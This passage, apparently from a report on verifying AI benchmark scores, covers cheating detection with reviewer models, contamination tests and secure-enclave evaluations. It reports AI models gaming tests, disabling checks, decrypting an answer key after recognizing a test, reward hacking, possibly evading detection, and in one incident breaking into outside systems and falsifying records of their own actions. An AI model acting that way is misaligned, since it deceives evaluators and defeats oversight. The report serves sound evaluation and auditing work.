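Evaluators therefore have language models do the first reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the run's grade, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer lists suspicious steps, with message numbers so that a person can find them, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating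 that CAISI reported.

The reviewer models needed some tuning. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and reducing false alarms later. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a lot, because they had been flagging honest solutions to puzzles whose answers can be hidden in many places.

The last step is to publish the score with and without the confirmed cases. Human checking makes it fairly certain that those cases are real, but it doesn't catch cases that the reviewer models missed, so the count is a minimum. An auditor could estimate how many cases the models miss by including transcripts with known cheating among those they review.

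### How often models do it

CAISI ran its tool over logs that it had collected earlier for other purposes. These are the shares of runs in which cheating led to a successful solution, all of them lower bounds:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
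| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for specific tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

A certificate covers one model, but the SWE-bench figures pool five, so they can look negligible even if one model has a problem. All five cases of gaming the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so they account for one percentage point of its score. Both cases of reading newer code came from o3 and account for 0.4 points of its score.

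On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, which suggests the problem lay more with the tasks than with any one model. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model it checked tried guessing answers on Cybench, and none of the guesses worked.

Search agents find leaked answers more often. In a 2025 study for Scale AI, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The rate was 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

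Retrieving an answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it, so the researchers ran the affected questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. A drop of that size on 3.4% of a benchmark lowers the total score by roughly half a point. This is small, but the detector only looked for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name, so it would have missed an answer on a blog. The result also may not apply to other products, since the researchers found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

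*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from Princeton, offers a broader but less thorough check. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers used a language-model tool to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks and found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer online. They checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which tests for false alarms but not for missed cases.

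The researchers' log analysis also found that a harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had leaked data, and they discarded its results. An auditor who re-ran the test with the developer's own harness would have reproduced the leak.

### Correcting the score

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions require a model to search the web, so auditors can't turn off web access to keep it from finding the answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model recognized that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Han and colleagues had warned the year before that more capable agents might get past simple encryption.

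In March 2026 Anthropic revised two scores in its *System Card* (2026) after improving its detection of cheating. In the single-agent version of the test, it found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the version where several copies of the model work together, it found 11, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

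Marking all 11 wrong would have given about 85.9%. That would have been too harsh, since the model could evidently answer most of those questions without the leak. Rerunning the affected questions with the leak closed is better when the auditor has the resources. However, Anthropic did all this itself and re-checked only its best-scoring single-agent set-up.

The corrections can be far larger on other tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reports its results in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these are hours of human work, and have nothing to do with how long the model runs. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

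p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The result, h, is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time.

For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's guidance for evaluators, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut to get credit. Excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. METR has relatively few very long tasks, and these largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so disqualifying a handful of answers can change the estimate far more than it would change a percentage score on a thousand questions.

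A model's score can vary widely depending on how evaluators count the runs in which it cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks without cheating, while discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and an auditor in that position should decline to certify a single score.

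### Closing the leaks without spoiling the test

Some fixes have almost no downside. Restoring the test files before grading undoes any edits a model made to them, and on SWE-bench Verified this defeated every such attempt CAISI saw. Deleting the later part of a project's history is also harmless, because a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up changes that haven't been made yet. Deleting the whole history is more questionable, since programmers do consult old changes.

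Cutting off internet access is a bigger step. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, and decided to run coding tests fully offline. For security tests, it still allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had also been consulting documentation and other legitimate references.

Removing web access from a search agent changes what the test measures. Han and colleagues found that web access roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores far less than removing search did, but it leaves copies of the answers on other sites available. Blocklists also cover only leaks that someone has already found. Scores also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, which may mean that later pages had leaked answers or that they contained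 other useful information.

Clear rules also help if the evaluator enforces them. CAISI now tells models which sources they may use and that crashing a server by any means other than the intended one will count as a failure. With the clearer instructions, its reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms.

Each of these fixes changes the conditions of the test, so an auditor who closes a leak should also report a score under the original conditions. Those conditions can be hard to find out. CAISI had left the internet on when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it learned that other evaluators had run the benchmark offline only by reading their published transcripts.

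### Protecting the logs

Keeping the logs lets people correct a score long after the test. SWE-bench's public archive of transcripts let outsiders assess later how much the project-history loophole had affected its leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reported three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced them from their own archive and disclosed them within five weeks. Where publishing every transcript would give away the questions, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks.

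A clean log is weaker evidence if the model can avoid suspicion. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but METR had warned in June that a drop in visible misbehavior could also mean that models had learned to evade detection, and that an ordinary test before release could not show which had happened.

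Auditors must also keep logs where the tested model cannot alter them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into outside systems in connection with a benchmark and falsified some records of their own actions.

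## Hidden and newly written test questions

A transcript shows what a model did during a test, but not what it had learned beforehand. Auditors can avoid this problem without examining the model if they use questions that were written after its training ended or never shown to its developer. The model cannot have trained on such questions, so it isn't reciting when it answers them correctly.

The drawback is that the new score comes from a different test. If it is lower than the announced one, the cause could be contamination, harder questions or both.

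### Questions from new competitions

Mathematics competitions produce fresh problems every year, and the organizers check that the problems are original. A team at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT uses them to test models on a public platform called MathArena. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe the procedure:

1. When a competition takes place, the team copies out the problems and answers and checks them for errors.
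2. Within hours or a few days, it runs each model four times on every problem, with the settings the developer recommends.
3. A program compares the model's answers with the official ones. A language model grades them as well, and a person looks into any disagreement.
4. The leaderboard flags every model that came out after the competition, because its developer could have trained on the problems.

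The team also ran its models on the previous year's competitions, whose problems had been online for a year. To allow for one year being harder than another, it compared the change in the models' scores with the change in human contestants' scores. If students at a given rank scored five points lower in 2025 than in 2024, an uncontaminated model's score should also drop by about five points.

Many models beat this prediction on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat it by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The researchers attributed this to HMMT being less well known and so less likely to end up in training sets. The prediction is reliable only if whatever makes a problem harder for teenagers makes it equally harder for models. A year with more tedious calculation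 might slow students down but barely affect a model, though it's hard to see how that could explain a 40-point gap.

By 2026 these competitions had become too easy. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and the team retired them because of saturation (top models all scoring near the maximum) and contamination. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes their replacements, which draw on new research papers. For the main one, ArXivMath, a language model screens the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and discards about 95% of them. It then reads each remaining paper in full and writes a question with a single answer. After another automated check, a person reviews the remaining questions. In August 2026 this process produced 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that had settled an open problem.

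An edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. That is very cheap for a research-level test, but the team still skipped July 2026 for lack of money. Models can use mathematical software during the test but not the internet, where they could find the paper. These are the latest ArXivMath scores:

| Model | August | September | October |
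|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and they take this as a sign that the monthly refresh works. That inference is reasonable, but editions of about 50 questions can only reveal large effects. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 18.5 points between September and October, while the other four models' scores fell by 1 to 7, and even the 18.5-point drop could be due to chance.

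Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts. This lessens the concern about having a language model write ArXivMath's questions.

New questions don't prevent developers from practicing for the format. The MathArena team used its own question-writing system to produce almost 6,000 practice questions from older papers, then trained a small model on worked answers to them. The model's ArXivMath score rose by 2.8 points. This is not contamination, because the test questions were still new to the model, so a certificate that covered only contamination would not disclose it.

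### Held-out sets run by their owner

A benchmark's owner can keep one set of questions secret and run every test itself, instead of writing new questions every month. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that tested o3 before its release, does this with its ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions, a model sees a few examples of colored grids being transformed and must apply the same rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and keeps the fully private set for its competition.

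Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation chooses which models to test and publishes the configuration, including the reasoning level and token limit. It sends the semi-private tasks to the developer's API once, at a cost of no more than $10,000. It leaves web search off because a search query could leak a task. Developers can't delay publication or use repeated tests to tune a model.

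Outside teams with open-source systems can apply for verification, which works more like an audit. The foundation reads the code to make sure it won't log the hidden tasks or send them to unknown services, then runs the system on the hidden tasks instead of the public ones. It accepts a new score only if the public and hidden results differ by no more than 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limit depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty.

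This builds a contamination test into the admission rules, but three points is a very tight limit for 120 tasks. Suppose an honest system can solve half of all puzzles of this kind. Its score on 120 of them has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it would land more than three points from 50% about half the time. Applied strictly, the rule would reject many honest entries.

Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. The foundation requires developers to agree not to retain any data, but it calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. An outsider cannot check whether a company kept a copy. Withholding the answers offers little protection here because people can solve the puzzles, so a developer could easily produce its own answer key. One proposed solution is to use secure enclaves, which could run the test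 without letting the developer see the questions.

In the meantime, the foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models get good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

### A newly written twin of an old benchmark

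Neither of these designs measures how much a particular old score is inflated. To measure that, an auditor can commission a new set of questions that matches the old benchmark as closely as possible.

The best-known example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI created in 2024 to check scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solutions, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one barely more often than by guessing.

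The first version of the study reported that some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems. A revised version put the largest drop at 8 points. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so their high GSM8K scores mostly reflected real ability. GSM1k is of little use now because grade-school problems are too easy for current models. The method would work on harder benchmarks, but it would cost far more because specialists would have to write the questions for a benchmark like GPQA.

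With less work, auditors can write new questions that imitate a format instead of a specific benchmark. FlagEval's *A Preliminary Contamination-Free Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, includes new puzzles in the style of an American radio quiz, along with problems from recent programming contests. This gives a less contaminated score for comparing models, but there is no earlier score to compare it with.

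### Turning the gap into an estimate

Suppose a model scores 85% on an old benchmark and 75% on its twin. The raw gap is ten points. To find out how much of it comes from harder questions, the auditor runs some models that came out before the old benchmark and so can't have trained on it. They average 62% on the old questions and 58% on the new ones. The new questions therefore cost a clean model about four points, which leaves

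estimated inflation = (85 − 75) − (62 − 58) = 6 points.

If the clean models had instead scored 58% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones, the estimate would be 14 points. New questions that are harder than the old ones make clean models look contaminated, while easier ones hide contamination.

Simple subtraction assumes that harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, which can't be true near 0% or 100%. A common fix is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before comparing. The clean models' gap is then about 0.17. Adding that to the log-odds of the tested model's 75% gives an expected score of 78% on the old questions, so the estimated inflation is 7 points instead of 6.

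Unlike in a re-run, the two scores come from different questions. Repeating the test won't remove the resulting uncertainty, but using more questions reduces it. With 1,200 questions in each set, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 30 in each, the margin is about 20 points. The 10 to 20 extra points on AIME 2024 are therefore weak evidence against any one model, while QwQ's 40 points are much stronger evidence. Finding the same excess in many models adds limited support, because they all answered the same 30 problems.

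Clean models are also hardest to find for difficult tests, where auditors need them most. No capable reasoning model was on the market when AIME 2024 took place. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on HMMT 2025, and auditors can learn little from such low scores about which of two hard tests is harder. A strong model with fully public training data could be used instead, provided someone had searched the data for the old questions.

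### When new questions are not really new

Competition organizers sometimes reuse old ideas without knowing it. The MathArena team used OpenAI's Deep Research to search the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were easy, and the team concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results. If a model would solve those eight AIME problems 80% of the time without having seen them, memorizing all eight would add about 5 percentage points to its AIME score.

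A new benchmark can also consist largely of old material. On February 18, 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells smart contract audits, reviewed it two weeks later. The benchmark's 120 flaws came from 40 earlier audits, mostly public contests in 2024 and 2025. Its makers turned off web access during the test and added a canary string, but neither measure removes what models have already learned.

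OpenZeppelin compared the age of the material with the models' training cut-offs, the dates when their training data supposedly ends. These were May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models had probably seen many of the reports, though the company did not measure whether either had memorized anything.

It then looked at the benchmark questions from after August 2025, which were the least likely to have been memorized, and concluded that at least four of the serious flaws in that subset were not real. One supposed exploit depended on a number wrapping around when it fell below zero, which the contract's programming language prevents automatically. Auditors who filter for recent questions will often face this problem, because people have had the least time to find mistakes in the newest questions.

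OpenZeppelin took developers' stated cut-off dates at face value, which an auditor shouldn't do. A stated cut-off may describe only pretraining, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can use newer material. A public release date is a safer boundary for a model that people have downloaded, because their copies can't change, but a developer can still update a model behind an API. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge that a company could in theory do this between a competition and their test, but consider it unlikely within a few days.

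### FrontierMath and its owner

Keeping questions secret from the public does little good if the developer under test has a copy. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

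After complaints in January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician said that he personally believed o3's score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test, which it did that April.

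No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the score was much less convincing because readers had to take the company's word that it hadn't. A developer can also benefit from having the test questions without training on them, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. To use these questions for reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have had to work out the answers itself. Because solving the problems takes a specialist, withholding the solutions protects FrontierMath better than it would protect ARC-AGI.

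However, the holdout is small. If a model solves 25% of 250 problems its developer has seen, its score on 50 unseen problems of equal difficulty could differ by up to 13 points in either direction by chance alone. This comparison could detect a model that had memorized most of the answers, but probably not one whose score was inflated by five points.

Balunovic and colleagues also object to private benchmarks because selective access puts other developers at a disadvantage. The ARC Prize Foundation also takes money from AI companies, but it names its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it.

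### Competitions as the standard

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose the more radical step of treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. On that view, a hidden benchmark can be used only once, and even the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private tasks count as leaked after the first commercial test.

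They recommend holding competitions regularly, with independent teams attempting a new task during the same limited period so that no team can learn from an earlier round. They accept that other researchers could not repeat the exact test later, but argue that the field should aim for a procedure it can repeat with new tasks.

Most of the paper's authors work for Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also have more than ten years of experience with leaks, which they discuss frankly. In a competition to detect simulated alien radio signals, the files' timestamps gave away the answers. In another, on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data and used it to their advantage. Still, hundreds of rival teams are more likely to discover a leak than a developer testing its own model is.

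The argument is strong for ranking models on a new task, but it is less helpful to an auditor verifying a score that a developer has already announced.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, seems to undercut the case for secrecy. The researchers studied 60 benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The researchers advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

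Their index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference).

S runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more saturation. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was about 3.4 points, so R was 0.3 and S was 0.92. The researchers deliberately make the standard error large by using the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so a 500-question test counts as about 22 questions. A benchmark can therefore be rated as saturated even if its full set of questions could separate the top models.

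The index does not measure contamination. Five uncontaminated models that have all mastered a subject will saturate a clean test. Contamination could even reduce saturation, if one developer's model had memorized the answers and scored well above the rest. The finding that private tests saturate therefore does not show that their scores are inflated.

The comparison also includes only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones, so the study could hardly have detected any benefit from secrecy. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and a random four would include none of these about 6% of the time. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, the result would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

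Its more reliable findings are that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated and that older ones tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age was not significant on its own. Adding new questions did not always prevent saturation either. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79% on it.

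## Running a secret test on a secret model

A test is no longer hidden once an evaluator sends it to a commercial developer's servers, as the ARC Prize Foundation has to do with its semi-private puzzles. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so that the evaluator can run the test on its own machines. This is easy with a downloadable model like Llama, but owners of closed models rarely agree to it because the weights are very expensive to produce, contain trade secrets and could be dangerous if misused.

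One side therefore has to expose its secret to the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

Evaluators have relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written for Google DeepMind by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), says such safeguards have long kept outside test questions confidential. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a company can accidentally leak questions into its own training data. The doubt also hurts honest developers, because skeptics can attribute any good score to a leak.

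### How an enclave keeps a secret

Google and its partners propose to get around this with secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Enclaves address a risk of renting a computer from a cloud company. The company could look at the customer's data while the machine is working on it, or run a different program and send back made-up results.

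The protection relies on secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The maker publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a genuine chip.

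Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who took the machine apart and read the memory would find only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave shuts down.

Encryption is no use if the software inside the enclave gives the data away. If remote login is still switched on, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program halfway through a test. The customer therefore needs to know exactly which software the enclave is running, and learns this from an attestation, a statement signed by a key rooted in the hardware. It works like this:

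1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Engineers call this step measurement.
2. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. The report also includes a new public key that the enclave has just created, so anything a customer encrypts with that key is readable only inside this enclave.
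3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The report must also contain a random number that the customer has just supplied, which prevents the operator from passing off an old report as new.
4. Only if everything matches does the customer send any data.

The comparison is only useful if the customer knows which software the expected hashes correspond to. Programmers write software as readable source code and then convert it into a file that a machine can run. Two people who convert the same source code often get slightly different files, for instance because the file records the time of conversion. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone can convert the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If the operator has swapped in another program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and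 publishing the mismatch.

The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so the customer has to trust Intel or AMD with it. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is identical for every user of the hardware, so a cloud operator can't tamper with it to spy on one user. They say that breaking the scheme would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude.

### From one secret to two

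So far the enclave protects a single customer from its landlord. A benchmark test has two customers, and they don't trust each other either.

The millionaires' problem is a standard example of this situation in computer science. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation, send in their balances and read the answer.

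This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a benchmark test, the developer has to supply the code that runs the model, and that code contains trade secrets. The evaluator may want to hide its grading method as well. If neither side can read the other's code, the evaluator can't be sure that the developer's code won't send the questions back to the developer.

Even a secret model's code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that anyone can find in open-source libraries. Trask and colleagues therefore propose letting the developer black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. A tool called syft-restrict checks this automatically. The evaluator can't see what the hidden code computes, but knows that the code can't send anything out.

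The full protocol has seven steps, which the two sides carry out with PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the grading code.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
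4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock-up of its model or benchmark for the other to practice on.
5. Each side uploads its real material, with code redacted where necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, sees confirmation that the redacted parts use only permitted operations, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

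The code review would protect secrets and also help an auditor reproduce a reported score. Developers often leave prompts, token limits and retry rules out of their announcements, but these would be in the code that both sides had to submit. The attestation would identify which version of the software ran.

### The Gemini pilot

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, and describes the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side had a real secret to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

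The first test with real secrets followed in the summer of 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it had described on release as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. The prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025) presents the benchmark as a standard way to assess the risk and reliability of AI products. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had withheld them, so no model had ever processed them.

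The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit, ran the test on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

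The partners published no scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment, mostly qualitative with some small-scale numbers. The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can complete the procedure with real assets, but it produced no result that customers could compare with Google's claims.

The name "double-blind" is also questionable. In a drug trial, it means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug. Here, each side was blind only to the other's secret, and AVERI's staff knew whose answers they were grading. That knowledge could bias their grading, which is what medical researchers use blinding to prevent. The bias would hardly matter for a mathematics test with fixed answers, but judging whether a reply about self-harm is acceptable leaves plenty of room for opinion.

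Human grading also limits what an attestation could certify, because the hardware can verify which software produced the answers but not the grades AVERI's staff gave them. A reasoning benchmark would be easier to certify, because a program inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only the total score.

Secrecy also makes flaws in the test harder to find. OpenAI studied SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and the models' failed attempts, and found that around 30% of the benchmark was broken. A developer that can see neither the questions nor its own model's answers cannot notice a faulty question or contest a grade. The evaluator would need other people to check the questions before the test, under similar secrecy.

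### Size, tools and paperwork

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to exceed that size. Testing one would require many enclaves with encrypted connections between them, and they name this as their next milestone. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclave technology as typically unsuitable for the largest models.

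Some benchmarks would be awkward to run in an enclave at any size. A web-search agent has to send queries out, and a query can reveal the test question. Coding tests are more promising because they can run offline, as CAISI already runs them, but the evaluator would have to load every required software package into the enclave beforehand.

Trask and colleagues estimate that computation would slow by less than 5%, although they take this figure from measurements that NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the pilot. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. They eventually want the process to be as effortless as the padlock icon in a web browser, but it is still far from that, since their project needed thirty co-authors.

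### Who would have to collude

The scheme assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against the customer. This is usually reasonable, since a cloud company has little use for a customer's payroll records and could lose a lot of business by stealing them. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, which made it the one participant with an obvious use for the questions.

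In the ideal design this would still not be fatal, because Google would need help from a chip maker to get past the encryption. But the pilot fell short of that design in several places, as Trask and colleagues openly acknowledge:

| Link in the chain | Ideal design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hidden code | Uses only operations from the agreed list | Partly unchecked, because rewriting Gemini's code was too much work |
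| Enclave's operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes | Outsiders can't reproduce Google's builds, which need private signing keys |
| Attestation report | Signature leads back to the chip maker, and each side checks it alone | Google's services sign and verify it |

The unchecked code is the most direct problem. The list of permitted operations was supposed to ensure that the developer's code could not send the questions out, but part of Gemini's code was exempt from it. The model server communicated over a local channel instead of a network connection, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

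The other two gaps weaken the checks on everything else. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the hashes from the code, but AVERI could not repeat that process itself. And because the attestation relied on Google's own services, Google acting alone could in principle have dishonestly approved a machine running different software.

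Nothing suggests that Google did any of this. It would have risked its cloud business for a few safety prompts, and AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement. But Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", although all three signed the technical report, which supports only the weaker claim that Google could not have seen the prompts without subverting its own systems. This is still an improvement on a contract, because exposing the prompts would take a deliberate act, not just a mistake such as leaking an ordinary log file.

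An obvious remedy is to rent the enclave from a company that doesn't own the model, which the protocol permits because either side can start the enclave. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines and trust the same hardware it asks evaluators to trust. Developers' willingness to do this would be a fair measure of how much they trust the technology.

A neutral cloud would not remove every risk. Whoever owns the building can get at the machines, and *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The participants discussed tamper-proof enclosures and sensors that detect interference. Researchers have also broken enclaves by other means, such as sending the processor malicious interrupts or tricking it into using two addresses for the same piece of memory. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret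 numbers could forge attestations that looked genuine.

### Tying the score to the model on sale

None of the seven steps in the Google protocol verifies that the weights in the enclave are those of the model customers use. A developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. The two can differ even without bad intent, as they did with OpenAI's o3.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had already designed a protocol that covers this. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send in the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and puts out a single aggregate result. It then signs a statement containing four things:

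- the hash of the weights
- the hash of the test code
- the hash of the questions
- the score

The enclave posts the statement to a public log. The hashes commit both sides to exact versions of the weights and the questions without revealing anything useful about either.

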